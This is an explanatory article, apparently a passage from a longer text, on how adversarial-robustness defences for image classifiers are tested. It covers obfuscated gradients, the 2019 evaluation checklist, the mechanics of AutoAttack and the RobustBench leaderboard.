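Obfuscation can also make adversarial training less effective. A network with thermometer encoding, trained against an attack written for the encoding, had a claimed accuracy of 80%. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% of adversarial training without the encoding, because the network had learned to resist only the weaker attack. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not change its robustness.

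In correspondence about these results, the creators of the LID detector stressed that they had intended it only as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence. The designers of the input transformations wrote that rebuilding images from patches might work better if the attacker did not know exactly how it was done. In 2020, Carlini and Guneet Dhillon, one of SAP's designers, published an erratum with a more serious correction. The 2018 tests had used a faulty reimplementation that weakened SAP. The original attack did not work on a correct version, but a new attack based on BPDA did.

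### The checklist of 2019

Such errors are easier to catch when designers publish their code, which only four of the nine groups had done by the time of the study. According to Carlini and colleagues, Athalye's team spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them. Their 2019 guide to testing defences, whose co-authors include Athalye, Papernot, Goodfellow and Mądry, contains a checklist of common mistakes. Its main requirements are:

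- State the attacker's goal, knowledge and limits, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.
- Design attacks for the particular defence and run them on the whole of it, including any processing of the image.
- Try attacks that use no gradients, and transfer adversarial examples from a similar network. Both should do worse than white-box attacks.
- Double the number of iterations and check that this breaks no further images.
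- For a randomised defence, fix the random values and check that the attack then succeeds.
- Publish the code and the trained network.

Another item on the checklist is to combine attacks image by image, so that an image counts as broken if any attack succeeds on it. Suppose two attacks each break 40 of 100 images. Separately, each gives an apparent robust accuracy of 60%. But if the two sets of broken images don't overlap, both attacks fail on only 20 images, and robust accuracy is at most 20%.

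Carlini and colleagues warn that the list is neither necessary nor sufficient. An ineffective defence could pass every item, while the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences at the time, did not satisfy all of them. A later version of the defence paper *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers the list point by point, but some of its answers are inadequate. Under the item on the attacker's goals and limits, it mentions that the defence has no detector and no obfuscated gradients, which doesn't answer the question. It also counts standard PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks as adaptive, although it adds one attack designed for its own model.

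### Reinforcement learning as a defence

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good choices. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) applies it to image classifiers. For each training image, the procedure draws a label, half the time uniformly at random and otherwise from the network's probabilities. The reward is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. In the paper's formula, a correct label produces the usual cross-entropy update and a wrong one produces none, so the method amounts to ordinary training that skips images at random.

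Zou and colleagues argue that this noise produces networks with smaller and less stable gradients. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between successive gradients during a PGD attack was about 0.8 for an ordinary network and about −0.2 for one trained by reinforcement learning (RL), so the attack kept reversing direction. They also combined both kinds of training with single-step adversarial training. These are the accuracies of a six-layer network on CIFAR-10:

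| Attack | Ordinary | Ordinary + adversarial | RL | RL + adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 90.1% | 88.5% | 87.6% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 7 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| Transfer from the ordinary network, ℓ2 budget 7 | – | 9.5% | 8.3% | 30.9% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 13.4% | 25.1% | 15.8% | 38.5% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 16/255 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| AutoAttack | 11.6% | 19.6% | 12.0% | 32.4% |

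The main claim for RL alone rests on the second row, where accuracy rises from 5.0% to 55.8%. That row uses 14 times the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10, and its result shows two of the five warning signs. First, adversarial examples transferred from the ordinary network reduce accuracy to 8.3%, so a black-box attack does far better than a white-box one. Second, when Zou and colleagues raised the ℓ2 budget from 0.25 to 7, a factor of 28, accuracy under PGD fell only from 75.0% to 55.8%.

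Their ℓ∞ results prove that the ℓ2 attack missed most of the adversarial examples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation that changes each by at most 16/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 3.48. Every adversarial example in the fifth row is therefore within an ℓ2 budget of 3.5, and robust accuracy at that budget is at most 4.2%, compared with the 65.5% that the ℓ2 attack gave.

The same attack also seems to fail on some ordinarily trained networks. It left one, a ResNet-18, with 46.1% accuracy at a budget of 7. Zou and colleagues attribute this accuracy to the network's architecture, but a failure of the attack is more likely, because other attacks had found median distances of about 0.1 on an ordinarily trained residual network for CIFAR-10.

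Zou and colleagues accept that RL alone doesn't remove adversarial examples and only makes them harder to find with gradients. They still see a practical benefit, because many testers use PGD by default. Athalye and colleagues had rejected this kind of reasoning in 2018, arguing that making an attack take ten times as long does not make a defence more robust. Here the attacker needs only an ordinary network to transfer examples from, which took about 20 minutes to train, compared with 300 for the RL network. The study also includes a theorem that limits how far the loss can rise along a PGD path, but adversarial examples may still exist off that path.

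The evidence for combining RL with adversarial training is stronger. The combination gains 13 percentage points over ordinary adversarial training under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, and also does better against transferred examples. But the gain is only about one point on the 100-class datasets CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, and clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 is 12 points lower. The combination's 48.6% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD in the table is also inflated, since examples transferred from the adversarially trained ordinary network reduce it to 22.6%.

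Zou and colleagues give the AutoAttack budget as 7.0 without a norm or unit, though the results would fit 7/255 under ℓ∞. They treat the last accuracy figure as the result of Square Attack, the suite's black-box attack, alone. But accuracy never rises from one attack to the next, so each figure probably shows the accuracy left after all the attacks up to that point. If so, the study has no separate test without gradients.

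The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of RL. The RL networks went through the training data 2,000 times and the ordinary ones 100 times, so the combined method had 20 times as much adversarial training. The researchers didn't design an attack for these networks, but they name this as future work.

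## How AutoAttack works

Many of the misleading results described so far came from attacks with unsuitable settings. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, runs four attacks with the same settings on every model. They had found that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 checklist could test their defences badly, which they attributed to the lack of a procedure that works without tuning.

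Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. A high score is only an upper bound on a defence's robust accuracy, and an attack written for that defence may lower the score.

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The other two are FAB, a minimum-norm attack related to DeepFool, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

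### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD starts with very large steps to explore the whole allowed region and shortens them when progress stalls, whereas ordinary PGD keeps its step size fixed.

The first step size is 2ε. Under ℓ∞ this is the full width of a pixel's allowed range, so one step can take a pixel from its lowest permitted value to its highest. Each update first computes an ordinary PGD step and then mixes it with the previous movement, which is known as momentum:

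qᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, k)) )

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + 0.75 · (qᵗ⁺¹ − xᵗ) + 0.25 · (xᵗ − xᵗ⁻¹) )

Here α is the current step size and Π is the projection back into the allowed region. Under ℓ2, the attack uses the gradient scaled to length 1 instead of its sign.

The two-pixel example from the section on PGD shows what momentum does. Changing the pixels by a and b levels raises the loss by 3a − b + ab/2, and each pixel may change by up to 8 levels, so the first step size is 16. Starting from the original image, Auto-PGD takes these steps:

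| Step | Gradient | PGD step leads to | With momentum | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, −1) | (8, −8) | (8, −8) | 0 |
| 2 | (−1, 3) | (−8, 8) | (−2, 2) | −10 |
| 3 | (4, −2) | (8, −8) | (3, −3) | 7.5 |
| 4 | (1.5, 0.5) | (8, 8) | (8, 4) | 36 |
| 5 | (5, 3) | (8, 8) | (8, 8) | 48 |

The first step has no earlier movement to carry over. After five steps the attack has raised the loss by 48, the maximum possible. Ordinary PGD with a step size of 16 would alternate between (8, −8) and (−8, 8) and never raise the loss above its starting value.

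Large steps are less useful near a maximum, where they overshoot. Auto-PGD therefore checks its progress at fixed points in the run. The checkpoints are fractions of the total number of iterations, starting with p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.22, and then

pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max( pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06 )

Each interval is 0.03 shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 0.06. With 100 iterations, the intervals are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6 iterations long, which puts the checkpoints at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, the attack halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

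- The loss rose on fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint.
- The attack did not halve the step size at the previous checkpoint, and it has not found a higher loss since then.

At iteration 22, the first condition holds unless the loss rose on at least 17 of the 22 steps. The second condition detects cycles that the first one misses. For example, if the loss keeps cycling through the values 1, 2, 3, 4, it rises on three steps out of four, so the first condition does not hold, but the best value stays at 4.

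Auto-PGD also returns to the point with the highest loss so far whenever it halves the step size. Smaller steps cover a smaller neighbourhood, so the attack should take them near the best point it has found. If it halves the step size at each of the first seven checkpoints, the step size falls from 2ε to ε/64. For the usual budget on CIFAR-10, this is a drop from 16 brightness levels to an eighth of a level.

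The checkpoints are fractions of the total number of iterations, so they come later in longer runs. With 1,000 iterations, the step size can first be halved at iteration 220. In Croce and Hein's experiments, longer runs raised the loss more slowly at first but ended at higher values.

### Why the scale of the logits matters

Adjusting the step size is no help if the gradient vanishes, as it did for distilled networks with very large logits. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

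∇L = −(1 − pₖ) · ∇zₖ + Σᵢ≠ₖ pᵢ · ∇zᵢ

where k is the true class. The more confident the network is in the true class, the smaller all of these weights become. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class the true one, the weights are −0.13, 0.12 and 0.02.

Multiplying the logits by 10 shrinks the weight on the true class to about −0.000000002, which becomes exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Multiplying them by 100 makes the other weights zero too. Under ℓ∞, the attack only uses the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient still works, but a gradient of exactly zero has a sign of zero and leaves the pixels unchanged.

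Croce and Hein's example is a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), the defence discussed in the section on PGD whose gradients are almost entirely zero. It classifies 81.30% of clean images correctly. At a budget of 0.031, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, while Auto-PGD with a new loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, reduced it to 41.16%.

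Most of this difference comes from the loss. Untargeted Auto-PGD with the new loss and five restarts left accuracy at 44.50%, so targeting the nine classes accounts for only about three of the 38 percentage points.

### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

The Carlini–Wagner logit difference avoids the softmax, but its size still changes with the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein wanted a loss that depends on nothing except the relative positions of the logits. Write z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ and so on for the logits in order from largest to smallest. The difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR loss, is

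DLR = −( zₖ − maxᵢ≠ₖ zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

The numerator is the lead of the true class over its strongest rival, and the denominator is the gap between the largest logit and the third largest. For logits of 5, 3 and 1 this gives −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by the same number multiplies the numerator and the denominator alike:

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | DLR |
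|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 0.14 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −20 | −0.5 |
| 500, 300, 100 | 10⁻⁸⁷ | −200 | −0.5 |

Adding the same number to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the network classifies the image correctly and positive when it misclassifies it. If the attack changed the logits to 3, 5 and 1, and the first class were still the true one, the loss would be +0.5.

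The denominator also affects which images the attack favours. With logits of 5, 3 and 1, the attack can raise the loss by bringing the second logit up to the first, and the loss rises more if the third stays low. This favours images on which two classes have nearly equal logits and the rest have much lower ones, as happens close to a decision boundary.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version. For a target class t, the loss is

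targeted DLR = −( zₖ − zₜ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎) )

The new denominator keeps the loss from being constant when the target is the class with the third-highest logit. With the old denominator, z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎, the numerator and denominator would be equal on every correctly classified image, and the loss would always be −1. With logits of 5, 3, 1 and −1 and the third class as the target, the new formula gives −4/5 = −0.8, which the attack can improve on.

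The untargeted loss needs at least three logits and the targeted loss needs at least four, so neither works on a two-class classifier, such as a detector that separates malicious files from harmless ones.

### What the step rule and the loss contribute

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with ordinary PGD on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, giving both attacks 100 iterations and five restarts. They ran PGD with and without momentum at three step sizes each. The table shows the average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD and under the best PGD setting overall, momentum with a step size of ε/4.

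| Loss | PGD, best overall setting | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit difference | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

On average, the automatic step size gains one or two points, while replacing cross-entropy gains four to six. But the comparison favours PGD, since a tester with a new defence would not know which of the six settings to choose, and the best one varied between networks. Even against the best setting for each network, Auto-PGD was stronger on 32 of the 43 networks with cross-entropy and on 35 with the DLR loss. Most of the networks where it lost had obfuscated gradients, and on those PGD did best with a constant step of 2ε, which Croce and Hein compare to a random search.

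The logit difference and the DLR loss perform similarly on average, but the DLR loss is preferable because its worst cases are less severe. On some networks, attacks using the logit difference left accuracy up to 21 points higher than attacks using the DLR loss did, while the DLR loss never did worse than the logit difference by more than 5 points.

On the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, targeting specific classes improved the attack further. One run against each of nine target classes beat five untargeted restarts in 35 of 36 cases, by up to 12.5 points. The targets are the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. Random restarts may all lead to the same wrong class, whereas separate targets make the attack explore different parts of the decision boundary. On MNIST, the untargeted version was usually better, but Square Attack was stronger than both.

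### FAB: following the boundary back towards the image

The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack looks for the smallest perturbation. Like DeepFool, it uses the logits and their gradients at the current point to compute a flat approximation of the decision boundary, then moves to that approximation. Croce and Hein made four changes to DeepFool's method.

The first concerns the limits on pixel values. Suppose the linear approximation of the score is 3u + 4v − 1 and the image is (0.1, 0.8), with a score of 2.5. The shortest step to a score of zero is (−0.3, −0.4), but it leads to (−0.2, 0.4), which has a negative pixel. DeepFool would clip this to (0, 0.4), where the score is still 0.6. FAB instead computes the nearest valid image on the flat boundary, here (0, 0.25). For a real image, this takes about as long as sorting the pixels, which is much less time than running the network takes. If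 no valid image lies on the flat boundary, FAB moves to the corner of the valid range closest to the boundary.

FAB also keeps the original image in view. At each iteration it projects both the current point and the original image onto the flat boundary, and continues from a point between the two projections:

next point = (1 − λ) · (projection of current point) + λ · (projection of original image)

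with λ = min( d / (d + d₀), 0.1 )

where d and d₀ are the distances from the current point and from the original image to the flat boundary. Both projections lie on that boundary, so any mixture of them does too. The limit of 0.1 keeps the mixture close to the current point, because the linear approximation was made there and may be poor further away. FAB then lengthens both steps by 5% to help it cross the real boundary.

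Unlike DeepFool, which stops as soon as the label changes, FAB then takes a backward step, moving a tenth of the way towards the original image, and continues from there. By repeating this, it follows the boundary to points closer and closer to the original. After the last iteration, a final search shortens the best perturbation. It estimates where the two classes tie on the line between the adversarial example and the original, checks the label there, and repeats this three times.

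The curved boundary used earlier to explain DeepFool shows the effect. From the starting point (1, 1.5), DeepFool's perturbation had length 1.84, while the nearest boundary point was 1.69 away. FAB, with the settings above, first crosses the boundary at its second iteration, at a distance of 1.78. The next three iterations bring this down to 1.73, 1.72 and 1.71, and the final search reduces it to 1.70.

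FAB's steps do not depend on the scale of the logits, for the same reason as DeepFool's. Croce and Hein demonstrated the benefit on a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues (2020). At a budget of 8/255, PGD with cross-entropy left 90.2% accuracy with both step sizes they tried. When they divided the logits by a million, the same attack left 12.9% accuracy with the smaller step and 2.5% with the larger one. FAB left 0.3% on the original network, without rescaling or tuning.

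In its basic form, FAB needs the gradient of every class's logit at each iteration, which takes too much time and memory with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted form that considers only the boundary between the true class and one target class, so the time and memory needed per iteration no longer grow with the number of classes. The target only sets the direction of the search, and any wrong label counts as a success. Since AutoAttack tests a fixed maximum perturbation size, ε, FAB's result counts only if its perturbation is no larger than ε.

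### Square Attack: random patches instead of gradients

Auto-PGD and FAB may both fail if a defence destroys the gradients, but the fourth attack needs only the network's output scores. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) bases it on random search, a method from the 1960s that proposes a random change and keeps it only if the result improves. Here, the result improves when the true class's score falls relative to the highest score among the other classes.

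Under ℓ∞, the attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe it shifts each colour channel by either +ε or −ε at random. Andriushchenko and colleagues had found that convolutional networks, which process images through small sliding filters, are especially sensitive to such stripes. Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. Choose a square at a random position.
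2. For each colour channel, add either +2ε or −2ε to the whole square.
3. Clip the result to the budget and to the valid pixel range.
4. Run the network, and keep the change if the lead of the true class has shrunk.

The step of 2ε can move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. Suppose a pixel's original value is 100, the budget ε is 8 levels and the current value is 92. Adding 16 gives 108, the top of the range. Subtracting 16 gives 76, which clipping raises back to 92. Every value always differs from the original by exactly ε, except in pixels close to black or white. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this step size because successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually have that form, and it uses the whole budget at every step.

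The squares shrink over time, as Auto-PGD's steps do, but on a fixed schedule. In AutoAttack, the first squares cover 80% of the image, and the attack halves this share after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 iterations. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, the side of the square falls from 29 pixels to 4. The original schedule has two more halvings, at 6,000 and 8,000 iterations, but AutoAttack stops after 5,000.

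All the pixels share an ℓ2 budget, so the attack must reduce the perturbation in one square to increase it in another. It picks two squares, restores the original pixels in one, and uses the freed budget to add a pattern with two peaks of opposite sign to the other. The perturbation always has ℓ2 norm ε before clipping to the valid pixel range.

Square Attack uses random search, yet on ImageNet networks its ℓ∞ version needed only between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier black-box attack of its kind. It can also beat white-box attacks. On eight of the nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack alone fooled the network on more images than any of the three gradient-based attacks did, and on the ninth it reduced accuracy to zero.

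### The assembled test

The standard version runs the attacks in a fixed order. The table gives each attack's settings, the number of queries for an image that survives, and the accuracy of Atzmon and colleagues' network when Croce and Hein ran that attack alone.

| Order | Attack | Settings | Queries | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 iterations | 200 | 79.67% |
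| 2 | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each | 1,800 | 41.16% |
| 3 | Targeted FAB | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each | about 2,700 | 40.73% |
| 4 | Square Attack | 1 run of 5,000 iterations | 5,000 | 47.99% |

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On this network, the four together left 40.22% of images robust, slightly fewer than FAB alone, because the other attacks broke some images that FAB missed. More importantly, combining the attacks protects against the failure of any one. A tester who had used only Auto-PGD with cross-entropy would have reported nearly twice the true figure, or more.

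The software removes an image from the test as soon as one attack breaks it, so later attacks run only on the images that remain. An image that the first attack breaks needs at most 200 queries, and one that no attack breaks needs about 9,700, so robust models take longest to test. The larger figure is about a fortieth of the number of queries Carlini and Wagner used for each image and target when they compared loss functions.

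Running the attacks in sequence also makes the log easy to misread. The accuracy printed after each attack reflects all the attacks run so far. A small drop after FAB may only mean that Auto-PGD had already broken the images FAB could break. To compare attacks, a tester has to use the option that runs each one separately on the whole test set.

### The plus and randomised versions

*AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), the code's documentation, describes two alternatives to the standard version. One of them, "plus", adds untargeted attacks, with five restarts each for Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, Auto-PGD on the DLR loss, and FAB. It keeps Square Attack and both targeted attacks. It takes more computation and is useful mainly where the untargeted attacks are stronger, as they often were on MNIST.

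The "rand" version is for defences that make random choices each time they run. It consists of two untargeted Auto-PGD attacks, one on cross-entropy and one on the DLR loss. At every step, each attack averages the gradient over 20 random draws, following the expectation-over-transformation method. The version leaves out FAB, whose adversarial examples lie almost exactly on the decision boundary, where a slight random change in the network can restore the correct label. It also leaves out Square Attack, which Croce and Hein had used in their 2020 experiments in a slower form that judged each change by its average effect over 20 runs of the network.

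Cross-entropy was the weakest loss on ordinary networks but the most effective on randomised ones, where it gave the lower accuracy in all nine of Croce and Hein's comparisons. They point out that maximising it keeps reducing the network's confidence in the true class. An adversarial example misclassified with high confidence is more likely to remain misclassified on the next random draw than one that only just crosses the decision boundary.

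Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) identify a weakness in how AutoAttack treats randomised classifiers in *AutoAttackFix*, a modified copy of the software. AutoAttack decides whether an image is adversarial from a single run of the network. If a perturbed image fools the classifier only one time in ten, and that one time happens to be the check, the software records a success and stops attacking the image, although a later attack might have found a perturbation that works every time. Croce and Hein avoided this in their 2020 results by running the classifier five times on each attack's output and keeping the image it misclassified most often.

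The standard version also changed in August 2020, when Croce and Hein replaced the untargeted DLR and FAB attacks with targeted ones, so an earlier result labelled "AutoAttack" may come from a different set of attacks. A version for ℓ1 followed in March 2021, which uses five target classes for Auto-PGD instead of nine.

### The warnings

Since September 2021, the software has checked for situations in which the standard version may be unsuitable or too weak. It prints a warning if:

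- the model gives different outputs when it receives the same image twice, in which case the tester should use the randomised version;
- the outputs look like probabilities instead of logits;
- the model appears to compute gradients or run an optimisation while classifying an image;
- the model has too few classes for the targeted attacks;
- Square Attack breaks a noticeable number of images that survived the three gradient-based attacks.

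The check for probabilities matters because the DLR loss is independent of scale only if it receives logits. If a confident network outputs probabilities of 1, 0 and 0, the loss is −1 and its gradient is zero, as the gradient of cross-entropy would be.

The warning about Square Attack is based on one of the signs of obfuscated gradients listed by Athalye and colleagues. It suggests that the true robust accuracy may be much lower than the final figure. The warnings do not change the robust accuracy that the software prints, so a reader who finds only that number in a paper cannot tell whether a warning came with it.

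### In what sense AutoAttack is parameter-free

Croce and Hein call their attacks parameter-free, which is accurate in the sense that nobody has to tune anything for a new defence. AutoAttack still contains many numerical settings. Auto-PGD has its initial step of 2ε, its momentum weight of 0.75, its 75% threshold and the three constants in its checkpoint formula. FAB has its limit on λ, its overshoot and its backward step, and Square Attack has its schedule. Croce and Hein chose all of these values, along with the number of iterations and target classes, and kept them fixed across datasets and models.

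The tester still has to specify the norm and the budget, provide a function that takes images with pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns logits, and decide whether the model needs the randomised version. No attack could choose the norm and the budget automatically, because they define what is being tested.

Fixing the settings stops designers from choosing weak ones, deliberately or not, and makes results from different papers comparable. But the same settings cannot be ideal in every case. In their original experiments with FAB, Croce and Hein used a smaller maximum λ and a much larger overshoot for ImageNet than for the smaller datasets, whereas AutoAttack uses the same values for all of them.

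The limit on computation can matter far more. One CIFAR-10 defence makes the network's output jump as the image changes, so gradients are of little use. Square Attack with AutoAttack's settings reduced its accuracy to 20.44%. When Croce and Hein doubled the number of queries and ran the attack ten times with restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

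## AutoAttack applied to published defences, and the RobustBench leaderboard

Croce and Hein tested whether one fixed set of attacks could replace careful tuning by running AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, most of them from recent leading conferences. Each paper had reported a robust accuracy for comparison. They attacked the designers' trained networks where they could get them, and otherwise retrained the networks with the designers' code. Several research groups did not reply or could not supply a model, so the sample omits some defences that may have been better or worse than the rest.

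### Forty-nine deterministic networks

For 48 of the 49 networks without random components, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the designers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight.

The table shows eight of the results. Carmon and colleagues (2019), Qin and colleagues (2019), Wang and Zhang (2019), and Zhang and Xu (2020) built on the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues (2020) replaced the usual activation function with one that keeps only the k largest values in a layer. Pang and colleagues (2020) changed the training loss, and Taghanaki and colleagues (2019) defended an MNIST network. The middle columns give the accuracy under two of AutoAttack's components, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and with the targeted DLR loss.

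| Network | No attack | Published | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
| Carmon | 89.69% | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 59.53% |
| Qin | 86.28% | 52.81% | 55.70% | 52.85% | 52.84% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 26.93% |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25% | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 18.50% |
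| Pang | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Taghanaki (MNIST) | 98.86% | 64.25% | 30.50% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (0.031 for Xiao) and 0.3 on MNIST.

The networks of Zhang and Xu and of Wang and Zhang were the most robust CIFAR-10 networks in the table by the published numbers, but under AutoAttack both fell below the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues. That network lost only three points, and perhaps fewer, since the strongest attack in the original paper had already reduced its accuracy to 45.8%.

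Only Qin's network did not lose accuracy, with AutoAttack's result within 0.03 points of the published figure. Its designers had tested it with a PGD variant, using 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. That test takes up to 72,000 queries per image, compared with about 9,700 for AutoAttack.

Many of the original tests probably relied too heavily on attacks with the cross-entropy loss. Five CIFAR-10 networks, including those of Wang and Zhang and of Zhang and Xu, lost between 23 and 40 points, and the published figure for each is within four points of its accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. On the Wang and Zhang network in the table, the untargeted DLR loss (with five restarts instead of one) cut accuracy from 69.62% to 36.58%, and targeting nine classes in turn cut it by another seven points. More steps with cross-entropy would probably not have produced most of this drop.

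The designers of one MNIST network trained it to be certifiable and proved that its robust accuracy is at least 93.32%. They had reported 96.38% under attack, and AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%. AutoAttack's estimate for this network is therefore at most 0.64 percentage points too high. The CIFAR-10 networks in the table have no such proof, so how far AutoAttack overestimates their robustness is unknown.

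### What each attack adds

For each of the four attacks, Croce and Hein looked for the network on which it did worst compared with the best single attack:

| Attack | Accuracy it left | Best single attack | Shortfall | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 32.34% | 20.44% (Square) | 11.9 points | Xiao |
| FAB, targeted | 79.28% | 20.44% (Square) | 58.8 points | Xiao |
| Square Attack | 71.43% | 0.53% (targeted DLR) | 70.9 points | Chan and colleagues (2020) |
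| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 89.48% | 0.00% (targeted DLR, FAB) | 89.5 points | Pang |

On Xiao's network, FAB failed on every image that the network had classified correctly. A tester who used only one of the last three attacks could have declared a nearly defenceless network robust. The targeted DLR attack is much more reliable on its own, and gave a lower accuracy than published on 45 of the 49 networks. FAB did so on 39, cross-entropy on 21 and Square Attack on 17, including all nine MNIST networks.

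On ordinary adversarially trained networks, the other three attacks add very little to the targeted DLR attack. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, 19 lost no more than 0.3 points when the full ensemble replaced the targeted DLR attack. On the six networks trained for ℓ2 robustness, the two gave identical results.

The exceptions are the reason for using four attacks. Without Square Attack, AutoAttack would have left Xiao's network with up to 32% accuracy instead of 18.5%. Combining attacks also helped a little on the Wang and Zhang network, where accuracy was 29.10% under FAB alone, 29.73% under the targeted DLR attack alone and 26.93% under the ensemble. The ensemble can still overestimate the robustness of a defence that defeats all four attacks.

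### Nine evaluations with randomness

Croce and Hein measured lower accuracy than published in all nine of their evaluations of randomised networks, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points in seven. These evaluations cover only three papers, however, and six of the nine are of the same network, JEM (Grathwohl et al., 2020).

JEM can refine an image in a number of random steps before classifying it. JEM-0 uses no refinement steps, and JEM-10 uses ten.

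| Version | Published, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | Published, ε = 4/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM-0 | 19.8% | 6.36% | 50.8% | 42.55% |
| JEM-1 | 41.8% | 8.15% | 67.1% | 45.49% |
| JEM-10 | 47.6% | 9.92% | 72.6% | 47.97% |

At 8/255, ten refinement steps had seemed to add 28 points of robust accuracy, but in the new test they added fewer than four. Even this smaller gain may be overstated, because Croce and Hein made the adversarial examples on JEM-0 and reused them on the other two versions. An attack that took the refinement into account might have succeeded more often.

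The other three evaluations covered two networks by Yang and colleagues (2019), which fell from 52.8% to 26.3% and from 40.8% to 18.2%, and one by Wang and colleagues (2019), which fell from 51.48% to 45.56%.

### Which models RobustBench admits

The 2020 results formed a ranking of defences that soon became a permanent leaderboard. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets out its rules. The leaderboard covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, uses the usual perturbation budgets, and tests every model with AutoAttack. It has separate rankings for image corruptions such as fog and noise, which involve no attacker.

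To enter the main rankings, a classifier has to meet three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the image are in general not zero.
- It gives the same output every time it receives the same image.
- It does not run an optimisation while classifying an image.

The conditions match the three kinds of obfuscated gradient that Athalye and colleagues had described. The first excludes thermometer encoding, the second excludes random resizing and padding, and the third excludes Defense-GAN.

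Croce and colleagues excluded models with zero gradients because testing them requires either gradient-free attacks, which are usually weaker, or a method like BPDA, which the tester has to adapt to each defence. They also knew of no competitive defence that relied only on zero gradients. They excluded randomised models because averaging over random draws is sometimes not enough to test them reliably, and because robust accuracy means something different when the label can change from run to run. They excluded models with an optimisation loop because gradients through the loop take a great deal of computation or are very hard to obtain, and because testers usually have to design special losses.

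They concede that these rules may bias the leaderboard, since randomness can really improve robustness and some certificates depend on it. They chose to test fewer models reliably, and promised to drop a restriction once there was a reliable standard test for the models it excluded. The top entry is therefore the best of the models that this test suits, and an excluded defence might be more robust.

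Designers must also have a public paper and give the maintainers the trained network, though they don't have to publish the network. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. If they don't have the network, they accept results only temporarily and mark them as unverified.

### How results from other attacks enter

The leaderboard has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest result from AutoAttack or any other evaluation. Anyone can submit an attack on a listed model, and if it succeeds on more images than previous attacks, only the best known robust accuracy falls.

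The two columns often differ very little. AutoAttack left the leading network of early 2021 with 66.58% accuracy, and the network's designers got 66.56% by adding another gradient attack. But an outside result can change the verdict on a defence. Stable Neural ODE attaches an extra block to a robust network whose own listed accuracy is 66.56%. Combining AutoAttack with examples transferred from another network left the defence with 64.20%, according to an old copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website. By the best known figures, the extra block did not improve robustness.

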